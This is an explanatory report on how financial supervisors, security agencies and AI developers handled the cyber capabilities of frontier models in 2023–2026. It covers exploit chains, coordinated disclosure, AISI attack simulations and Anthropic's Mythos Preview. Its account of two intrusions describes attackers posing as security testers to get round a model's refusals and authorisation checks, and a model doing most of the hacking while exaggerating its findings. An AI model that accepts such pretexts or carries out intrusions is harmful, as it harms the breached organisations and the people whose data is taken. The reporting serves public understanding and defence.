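# Government responses to the cyber capabilities of frontier AI: how financial authorities, AI developers and security agencies work together

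## What frontier models changed and which authority can instruct whom

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train them to write text, answer questions and produce code. By the spring of 2026, the best of them could also find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit those flaws, with little human help. Criminals, hostile states and the people who defend computer networks can all use this ability. Because of it, finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and security agencies began dealing directly with AI developers.

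A bank supervisor can inspect a bank and tell it what to fix, but financial authorities generally cannot tell an AI developer which models to train, when to release them or who may use them. Much of what governments tried in 2026 therefore depended on the developers' consent, and it is still unclear how far such cooperation can go.

### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Most are ordinary programming mistakes, such as failing to check the length of what a user types or accepting a password reset from someone with no right to request one. Large programs contain many such mistakes, and nobody knows where all of them are. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed.

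Before a flaw can do damage, somebody has to discover it and build an exploit, which is working code or a method that turns the flaw into unauthorised access or damage. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, adds a further step called weaponisation, which means preparing an exploit so that it works systematically or at scale. According to the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), human experts used to need days or weeks to craft a weaponised exploit, while frontier models need minutes or hours.

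Using an exploit to get in is only an early stage of an attack. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, an institution that central banks own), sets out the stages using a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For example, a bank's staff may connect from home through a remote-access program with a flaw in it. The attacker finds out which program the bank runs and uses an exploit to get onto one machine. That machine probably holds little of value, so the attacker arranges a way back in after a restart, searches for stored passwords and acquires an administrator's rights. The attacker then moves from one machine to the next towards payment systems or customer records, which is called lateral movement. Finally, the attacker steals data or encrypts the bank's files with ransomware. The paper cites an industry estimate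 that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to get from their entry point to other systems.

Older AI tools already helped with parts of this, such as writing deceptive emails. According to Crisanto and colleagues, frontier models differ in being able to find vulnerabilities and combine several into one effective exploit. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) explains why the work suits a language model. An attack proceeds in a fixed order, and each step produces logs and error messages that a model can read, with immediate feedback on whether the step succeeded. The paper puts the computing cost of attempting one full attack at $5,000 to $10,000 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model whose restricted release set off the events of 2026, and at as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. However, a cheap model may well fail where an expensive one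 succeeds.

An attacker using a frontier model still has to choose a target, keep access and avoid detection. Crisanto and colleagues point out that weak authentication and known but unpatched flaws remain the leading causes of breaches.

### From a report to a patch

Repair has its own sequence. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker's staff validate the report, which means confirming that the flaw is real and working out how serious it is. They then write a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability, and customers install it. Security professionals call the managed version of this process coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The reasoning, as CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate* presents it, is that users deserve to know about flaws in the products they use, but publishing the details before a fix exists exposes those same users to attack. (CERT/CC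 is a long-established coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University.)

A go-between often helps, and in the United States this is one of the jobs of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defence agency. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, its analysts collect reports, remove duplicates, and work with the vendor to study the flaw and develop a fix. Where possible, they give users time to test and install the fix before everyone publishes together. Software makers usually get 90 days before publication, according to the ESRB. If a vendor does not respond, or will not agree to a reasonable schedule, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after its first attempt at contact, whether or not a patch exists.

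Published vulnerabilities receive a standard identifier, called a CVE (common vulnerabilities and exposures) number, and a severity score of up to 10. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about seven new critical entries (those scoring 9 or more) a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day in the weeks after 1 April 2026. They warn against attributing the whole increase to AI, because the software industry and the number of people searching for flaws have also grown.

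The process tends to stall at installation. Banks test a patch first because a bad update can stop a payment system, just as an attack can. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (ESRB, 2026) cites estimates that this cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. But testing leaves systems exposed for longer, and so does neglect. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities that CISA classed as critical in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon figures that Crisanto and colleagues quote.

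A patch also helps attackers. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to see which lines the maker changed, and so where the flaw was. Every customer who has not yet installed the update is then a target. This comparison used to take skilled labour, but the ESRB reports that current models do it consistently and very fast. Attackers may therefore work out how to exploit a flaw before a bank can test and install the patch. The bank can skip some of the testing and risk an outage, or stay exposed until the testing is finished.

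Keeping flaws secret for longer does not avoid the problem. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide written with four partner agencies, warns that attackers may discover a flaw independently during a long embargo, and that a secret is more likely to leak when many parties share it.

### Why banks are exposed together

Banks run much the same operating systems, rent computing from the same few cloud companies and build on the same open-source code, which volunteers often maintain. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), treats scale as the main danger and gives less weight to new kinds of attack. One flaw in a shared component can expose many institutions to attack within a short period. The ESRB argues that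 the financial system has coped with cyber incidents so far partly because successful attacks were rare and seldom overlapped. Its analysts worry most about payment and clearing systems because banks have few substitutes if one fails.

Firms' incentives also make cheaper discovery of flaws more of a problem. Defenders must protect every system all the time against attackers who need only one way in. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that firms are likely to search for and disclose flaws in shared code less than the system as a whole needs, because a firm that pays to find a flaw bears the whole cost while other users of the code get most of the benefit. They see this as a direct case for public coordination of scanning and information-sharing.

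Defenders have, or can get, the same models. The ESRB still expects attackers to hold the advantage in the short to medium term, because they don't have to guarantee uptime or follow change-control rules. Over a longer horizon, it expects the defensive gains to outweigh the offensive ones, as with earlier technologies. This forecast depends heavily on who gets the strongest models first and how quickly software makers and banks can handle more fixes.

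### Who can instruct whom

Three kinds of organisation are involved: financial authorities (finance ministries, central banks and the supervisors of banks and markets), security agencies that handle cyber defence or signals intelligence, and AI developers, which are private companies. Two public testing bodies, one American and one British, act as intermediaries between governments and developers and measure what the models can do.

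| Body | What it is | Whom it can instruct |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Finance ministry | National banks, through an independent bureau, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency |
| Federal Reserve | US central bank | Bank holding companies and state-chartered member banks |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | US signals-intelligence agency, in the Department of War | Operators of the government's national security systems |
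| CISA | US civilian cyber-defence agency, in the Department of Homeland Security | Civilian federal agencies |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US model-testing body, in the Department of Commerce | Nobody |
| Bank of England | UK central bank; its Prudential Regulation Authority supervises banks and insurers | Banks, insurers, payment and clearing systems |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | UK supervisor of conduct in financial firms and markets | The firms it regulates |
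| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | UK cyber-defence agency, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ | Nobody in the private sector |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK model-testing body, in the science and technology ministry | Nobody |
| European Central Bank (ECB) | Central bank of the euro area | The area's larger banks, directly |
| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | International forum of finance ministries, central banks and supervisors | Nobody; members choose whether to adopt its recommendations |

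Bank supervisors can demand documents, question managers, require a bank to fix problems by a set date and impose penalties if it does not. Much of this work now concerns operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep critical services running through a disruption or restore them afterwards. Supervisors can also reach some technology companies indirectly, through rules on how banks manage their outside suppliers. Those rules cover the service a bank buys, but they give supervisors no authority over the model's release to others, including people who might attack the bank.

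Security agencies know more about attackers than financial authorities do, but they have authority over fewer private firms. CISA's binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies. One directive requires those agencies to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports. CISA offers banks and software companies help and advice. The NCSC likewise works mainly through guidance and cannot make a private company install software updates. Computer Weekly reported that the agency had called on all organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes flaws that software makers left in their products for years.

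Developers decide what to train, which safeguards to build in against harmful requests, and whether to sell a model to everyone or confine it to chosen organisations. They have less control over a model's cyber skill. The ESRB notes that developers trained the current models mainly to write good code, and that skill at finding weaknesses in code came with it. A government that wanted models to be worse at finding weaknesses would probably have to ask for models that are worse at writing code, and coding ability is among the things customers pay for.

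The authorities most worried about the banks thus have little power over the source of the risk. Adrian and colleagues described the governance of frontier AI in June 2026 as "largely voluntary and developer-led". These authorities also have little power over whether defenders get access to the models. According to Reuters, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told Bloomberg TV on 29 May 2026 that British banks were still waiting to check their systems with Mythos. He said that Anthropic was willing to let them, but that the matter seemed to be caught up in a process with the US administration. Bailey could instruct the banks but had no authority over Anthropic or the US government.

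European law goes further than most. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and sets stricter duties for models that pose systemic risk. The European Commission enforces those duties, not the ECB. A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires makers of software and hardware to handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's life, but it does not fully apply until December 2027.

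### Requests, expectations and orders

Governments used three instruments in 2026, and they differ in what happens to a company that does not comply.

A company can decline voluntary cooperation without breaking any law. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for a framework in which developers may give the government early access to models with advanced cyber skills.

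A supervisory expectation is a supervisor's account of what good conduct looks like under rules that already bind the firm. In the *Joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience*, the FCA, the Bank of England and the UK Treasury told financial firms that their boards should understand frontier AI risks, and noted that the statement was not intended to set new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), still read it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. Ignoring the statement would not itself break a new rule, but an examiner could later find that a bank that did so had failed to comply with an existing one.

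The recipient of a legal order must obey it or face penalties. In June 2026, for example, a US export control directive led Anthropic to disable foreign users' access to two of its models.

A request can carry more force than its wording suggests. The ECB "requested" that the larger euro-area banks draw up action plans by 31 October 2026, and the banks know it can follow the request with an order. American developers have a similar reason to take voluntary requests from the US government seriously. The executive order rules out any mandatory licence for new models, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini observed that this exclusion does not mention export controls, and that a model the government singles out for its cyber skills is a strong candidate for them. The Bank of England and the ECB have no comparable power over the same developers.

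## 2023 to March 2026: voluntary testing and the first warnings

Well before April 2026, AI developers were talking to governments about dangerous capabilities, and banks were talking to their supervisors about cyberattacks. These discussions involved different officials and had little connection to each other.

### Developers and governments

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made public promises to the Biden administration. Under the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, they agreed to test their systems before release for dangers including cyberattacks, partly with independent experts, and to share information about managing risks. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), lists eight commitments.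 One concerns red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack or misuse a system to find its weak points. The companies could choose their own testers, and the White House document set no penalty for breaking a promise.

President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed on 30 October 2023, added a reporting duty for companies training the largest models. They had to share certain safety test results with the government, according to Goldman (2026) in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. The order invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, but it gave officials no power to block a release. President Trump revoked the order, including the reporting duty, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

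Britain and the United States both set up institutes to test AI models during this period. In 2023, the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and, in 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI). At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, several leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. The US AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that develops measurements and technical standards.

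In August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would receive major new models from each company before and after public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies and to work with its British counterpart on recommendations (Nextgov, *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*, 2024).

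If the testers had found that a new model could break into a bank's network, they could have told the developer, proposed safeguards and warned colleagues elsewhere in government, but the developer could still have released the model immediately.

The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Congress approved up to $10 million in January 2026 to expand CAISI, but Goldman cites a conservative think tank, the America First Policy Institute, that still considered it underfunded compared with similar bodies abroad. Gary McGraw, who runs a security nonprofit, told her that many of the risks are inside the models, where only the developers can manage them, and that regulators should insist on looking inside. Testing one company's model also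 doesn't protect banks from an attacker who uses another company's.

### Banks and their supervisors

The financial sector's arrangements are older. Banks set up the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in 1999 as a non-profit network to share intelligence about cyber threats. Its members operate in 75 countries and hold about $100 trillion in assets, according to FS-ISAC's *CMORG AI Taskforce Publishes AI Guidance* (2025).

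In Britain the central body is the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank of England runs jointly with UK Finance, the banks' trade association. The Bank's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* says the group has about 25 members, made up of banks, insurers, payment and clearing firms, the financial authorities and the NCSC. The Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority and UK Finance each provide a senior executive to co-chair it. The Bank does not list AI developers among the types of member.

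CMORG looks for risks that no single firm can handle, and its specialist subgroups write guidance and contingency plans. Its Sector Response Framework sets out how firms and authorities contact one another and make joint decisions once an incident spreads beyond one firm. Another framework helps a firm reconnect safely to the rest of the sector after an attack. Banks and authorities rehearse together every two years in an exercise called SIMEX. The 2024 scenario was an infrastructure failure so severe that the whole sector had to shut down and restart. A smaller partnership under CMORG, the Financial Sector Cyber Collaboration Centre, analyses incidents and circulates its findings.

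All of this is voluntary. Firms choose whether to provide staff for the subgroups and whether to use CMORG's tools, which are neither rules nor supervisory expectations. The FCA runs a parallel programme of up to 140 firms on similar terms, and it added no new expectations when it published the group's 2025 discussions (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). But a bank that volunteers for CMORG works with its own supervisor, whereas CAISI's testers had no power to instruct the AI developers that volunteered models.

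Before 2026, CMORG's work on AI dealt mostly with the risks of banks using it themselves. The guidance review that its AI taskforce published in May 2025 covers data protection, supplier contracts, security controls and staff training for generative AI. Some officials were already considering external threats. In September 2025 Oakes (2025), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told CMORG's conference that AI could increase the sophistication and scale of attacks on financial institutions. She cited a study in which about 4% of listed firms in advanced economies had suffered a cyber incident in 2023, compared with 25% of financial firms.

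### Two attacks that used commercial models

In the same month, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its coding tool. Over the next ten days its investigators mapped a spying operation, which they attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded, including some against technology companies and government agencies, but did not say whether the attackers got into any banks.

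The attackers got the model to help by posing as security professionals who were testing defences. Anthropic estimated that the model then did 80–90% of the hands-on work of the intrusions. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The attackers had to check the model's results because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work.

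Outsiders could verify little of this. Anthropic released no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders search their own systems for the same intruder. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that independent researchers disputed the account for that reason. Anthropic also corrected its public summary a day after publishing it. The summary had said the model made thousands of requests per second, when it had made thousands in total, often several per second. Anthropic's records are good evidence of what the attackers asked the model to do, but weaker evidence of what happened inside the victims' networks.

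Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with authorities it did not name. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity. Until then, other banks depended on the company or those authorities to pass on anything useful.

In the second case, one or more intruders broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 and took more than 150 gigabytes of data. Crisanto and colleagues, drawing on an investigation by the security company Gambit Security, write that the data related to up to 195 million people. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the files presumably contain duplicates or records of people who have died. Check Point Research considers the evidence for this case stronger than that for the espionage campaign because investigators recovered a forensic record. Crisanto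 and colleagues and Check Point Research describe a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group.

The intruder used two products that anyone could buy, Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gambit estimated that Claude Code, which costs from about $20 a month, carried out 75% of the remote hacking activity. Claude refused some requests and asked for proof of authorisation, but the intruder found ways round these checks. A person still directed the campaign and broke into several of the agencies by hand. Ordinary precautions, such as installing patches and changing passwords, would have closed many of the security gaps.

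A state-sponsored team and what may have been one criminal had used similar tools within a few months of each other. Anthropic later reviewed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It rated 33% of the actors as medium or high risk in the first half of that period and 56% in the second, according to Crisanto and colleagues. These figures cover only the actors Anthropic caught, and better detection of serious attackers could also have raised the share.

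### What British testers measured

Cases like these show that an attack happened, but not how fast the models are improving. To measure that, AISI built cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model tries to carry out an attack on its own. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and breaks an intrusion into 32 steps. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to steal login details, move through the network and copy sensitive data from a protected database. AISI counts how many steps the model completes. A human expert would probably need 14 to 20 hours to complete all 32.

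*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises results that the NCSC published on 30 March 2026. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress on the simulated attack. By early 2026 the best one got more than halfway through, completing nearly six times as many steps as its predecessor. A full attempt cost about £65, a small fraction of the later estimate for Mythos Preview.

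No public model had yet finished the scenario. Models performed much worse in stages such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and when they had to manage several processes at once. The NCSC also found that the models' attacks tended to be fairly easy to detect.

The test leaves that last point mostly unexamined. Its networks are small and undefended, with nobody watching for intruders and no serious penalty for setting off an alarm. A bank that monitors its systems closely is a harder target. On the other hand, AISI limited runs to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and found that performance would probably have kept rising with a higher limit.

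AISI also tracks shorter tasks, which it ranks by how long they take a human expert. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of task models could handle was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The newer figure is approximate, because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. But the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is removed from the data, so the trend does not depend on one unusually good model.

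AISI passes its findings to organisations such as the NCSC, which also sits on CMORG. Britain therefore had at least one route by which the results of AI model tests could reach banks as advice. The March results went through this route only eight days before Anthropic announced a model that later finished the whole scenario.

### The dispute between Washington and Anthropic

Meanwhile, relations between the US government and Anthropic, the developer of that model, had broken down over military use of the company's Claude models. AFP's *US Treasury says stopping use of Anthropic's tech* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept unconditional use and that the company refused. FedScoop reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep safeguards against using the technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

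On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase out existing systems. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk to national security" and told the military's contractors and suppliers to stop doing business with it. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), a bulletin for government contractors, notes that earlier targets of the label included foreign technology firms.

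The Treasury followed on Monday, 2 March, when Secretary Scott Bessent announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products (Salcedo, 2026). He added that "no private company will ever dictate the terms of our national security". The Federal Housing Finance Agency and the two mortgage companies it oversees, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, did the same, according to Reuters. Satter and Rozen reported that the State Department and the health department also stopped using them, as agencies switched to rivals such as OpenAI.

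The Pentagon had more difficulty giving up Anthropic's tools. Its chief digital and AI officer said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to begin moving away from the ones then supporting military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

The timing was especially bad for the Treasury, whose programmers stopped using Anthropic's models day to day about five weeks before the department had to judge what the newest one could do to banks. A spokesman told FedScoop that the department's most common use of Anthropic's products was Claude Code, for its software developers.

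The dispute's lasting harm is harder to judge. The president's order concerned what agencies used and did not forbid officials to talk to the company. By early May, Trump was telling CNBC that Anthropic was "shaping up", although the company was still fighting the designation in court. Goldman suggests that the bad feeling also had older causes, including Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials. One of them was Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US testing institute. Distrust may have affected the institute too. In the spring the administration dismissed a new CAISI head, Collin Burns, within days of his arrival. He had worked at Anthropic, but the officials who spoke to reporters complained only that nobody had told them of his appointment. A testing body that cannot easily hire from the developers will struggle to find people who know frontier models well.

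The dispute also makes it harder to call developers' cooperation with the US government voluntary. Anthropic broke no law by refusing the Pentagon's terms, yet within days it lost federal customers and was given a damaging label. Any developer deciding whether to share an alarming test result with the government now had to consider what else the government might ask for.

### Was there a coordination gap?

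Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers had prepared to prevent disasters but not to deal with them. The safety policies of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI set capability thresholds. If a model crosses one, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. Mengesha objects that these triggers are internal, so a government, cloud company or bank cannot tell from them what the developer would do if prevention failed. The developer does not know what the others would do either, so they would all be discussing their responses for the first time during a crisis.

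He attributes this to incentives like those that discourage firms from searching shared code for flaws, because the developer alone would pay for slowing a release or keeping staff on standby. Vague plans also leave a company more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Other fields have dealt with similar problems by agreeing on procedures in advance. Nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying accidents, and the International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time.

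Mengesha proposes that a public authority run a registry in which developers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for a shared set of scenarios. Each organisation would state what would trigger action, what it would then do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and the participants would rehearse the plans.

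The espionage campaign fits his argument. Anthropic decided by itself whom to notify, what to publish and when, and it published too little for other defenders to search for the same intruders. His broader claim, that there was no agreed path for escalating an incident, does not hold for finance, where CMORG had such a path and rehearsed for emergencies. In December 2025 a G7 group led by the US Treasury and the Bank of England also published principles for responding collectively to cyber incidents in finance, covering governance, coordination and links with other frameworks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT publishes G7 fundamental elements of collective cyber incident response and recovery* (2025). These arrangements had no regular place for AI developers, and inviting developers to join them might have been quicker than building a registry.

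Mengesha's evidence is also fairly thin. He reasons from a few companies' policies and from comparisons with other industries, without systematically reviewing what the policies contain. He grants that OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to propose more transparency and coordination, apparently because of software vulnerabilities, but thinks the proposals do not amount to a joint response. He accepts that organisations might file plans they had no ability or intention to carry out.

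He answers such objections by arguing that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later, and that even a few willing participants would reduce the uncertainty. That seems right, but it assumes there are willing participants. In March 2026 a registry for finance would have required the US Treasury and Anthropic to exchange plans while the Treasury was removing Anthropic's software from its computers.

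## April 2026: Anthropic restricts Mythos and the Treasury calls in the banks

On Tuesday 7 April 2026, five weeks after the Treasury stopped using Anthropic's products, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it would not release the model to the public. That morning Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of seven large banks in Washington to discuss cyber risk.

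### The announcement

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks of use, it had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted access to selected organisations for defensive work. It presented the restriction as a head start for defenders, because it expected similar skills to spread soon. It hoped to offer models of this class widely once its safeguards could detect and block their most dangerous output.

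*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to search for vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to test for them and wrote a report. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain something interesting. Another copy then filtered out real but trivial findings. Human contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

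One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A computer receiving data tells the sender which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each stretch was within the expected range but did not check the start. An attacker could send a start number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD then treated the number as both below one limit and above another. This combination was supposed to be impossible, and it made OpenBSD write to an invalid memory address and crash. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

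Anthropic worried more about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and then combine those into a complete one. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried several hundred times to exploit flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, and succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. Engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had one by morning.

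Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws still had no patch, so Anthropic withheld the details. For some flaws it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that would later let anyone confirm that Anthropic already had a given document when it published the hash. It promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. Its claim that thousands of the flaws were serious was partly extrapolated. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic sent them the reports that looked most severe, so the sample may not represent the rest.

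### What Washington knew beforehand

Anthropic said on 7 April that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about what Mythos could do in attack and defence. The Miami Herald reported that the company had briefed senior officials across the government before the limited release. An Anthropic official told Axios that these briefings included CISA and the Department of Commerce. The department's testing body, CAISI, was reportedly testing the model (Axios, *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

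About a week before the release of Mythos, Bessent and Vice President JD Vance held a call with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the heads of Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. They asked about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relays a CNBC report.

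The federal reporting duty that might have required such briefings ended in January 2025. Anthropic apparently briefed officials voluntarily, while it was fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain label in court.

Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, cites unnamed people who said financial institutions had also warned of the danger to critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems. One of these, Fedwire, lets banks send each other money instantly. In the first quarter of 2026 it carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion. Private alternatives exist but could not handle all of its transfers if it failed, and banks had worked with the Treasury and the Fed for years on other ways to move money in an outage. Powell therefore had two reasons to worry about a model like Mythos, because the Fed both supervises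 banks and runs a payment system they all depend on.

### Half an hour at the Treasury

The Federal Reserve's *Chair Powell's calendar* (2026) puts the meeting at the Treasury from 8:00 to 8:30 a.m. Besides Bessent and Powell, it lists the chief executives of Bank of America (Brian Moynihan), Wells Fargo (Charlie Scharf), Goldman Sachs (David Solomon), Citigroup (Jane Fraser), Morgan Stanley (Ted Pick), BNY (Robin Vince) and State Street (Ronald O'Hanley). Press reports, which relied on unnamed sources, had named only the first five. BNY and State Street are less well known to the public, but they hold securities and process transactions for much of the financial industry. Powell had spoken to Vince by phone the evening before, and he called the head of PNC, another large bank, later that morning. The calendar does not give the subject of either call.

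People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase had been unable to attend. JPMorgan was the only bank among the launch partners Anthropic named that day, so it already had access to the model.

Two senior officials have confirmed the meeting and its subject on the record. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News that the bankers were in town for other meetings and that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks to make sure that they were aware of them". Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a republished Reuters report, includes the quotation. In an interview on 13 April, transcribed in Semafor's *Bessent* (2026), Bessent said that the press had "overdramatized" the meeting. He said that the chief executives happened to be nearby and that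 he wanted to discuss cybersecurity and large language models and hear their thoughts.

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said that officials had called the meeting because of Mythos and similar models and wanted banks to take precautions. Some of these sources added that Powell's presence showed a concern about the financial system as a whole, unrelated to the administration's dispute with Anthropic.

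Bessent's account and the press reports conflict less than his complaint suggests. Many of the executives were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the largest banks, which explains how officials could assemble them quickly. But a treasury secretary and a Fed chair seldom call in seven bank chiefs at eight in the morning for a general discussion of technology. Hassett spoke of "a sense of urgency" on Fox News on 10 April. PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks* reports that by 3 May Bessent was calling the latest model a "step change" and telling an interviewer that Americans should worry about AI hacking into their bank accounts.

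Hassett also said in the 10 April interview that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic described the restriction as its own decision and tied any wider release to progress on its safeguards. It mentioned discussions with officials but no agreement to wait for them. Both accounts may be partly true, since a company that has already decided to wait loses little by promising the government that it will. Whether there was such an agreement would matter if Anthropic wanted to release the model and officials did not.

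### What a warning can do without legal force

Neither Hassett nor Bessent described any order, deadline or new rule. The meeting was a convening, in which officials use their standing to gather people and tell or ask them something without invoking a legal power.

Calling in chief executives can change who inside a bank takes charge of a problem. A chief executive can more easily accept the cost and outage risk of faster patching on behalf of the whole bank than a head of security can. Meeting several chief executives together also helps because their banks are connected, so each has reason to care whether the others act.

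Powell's presence added some pressure, because the Fed's examiners visit these banks regularly and could ask hard questions of any bank that had ignored the warning. US rules already require banks to hold some capital against operational risks such as cyberattacks.

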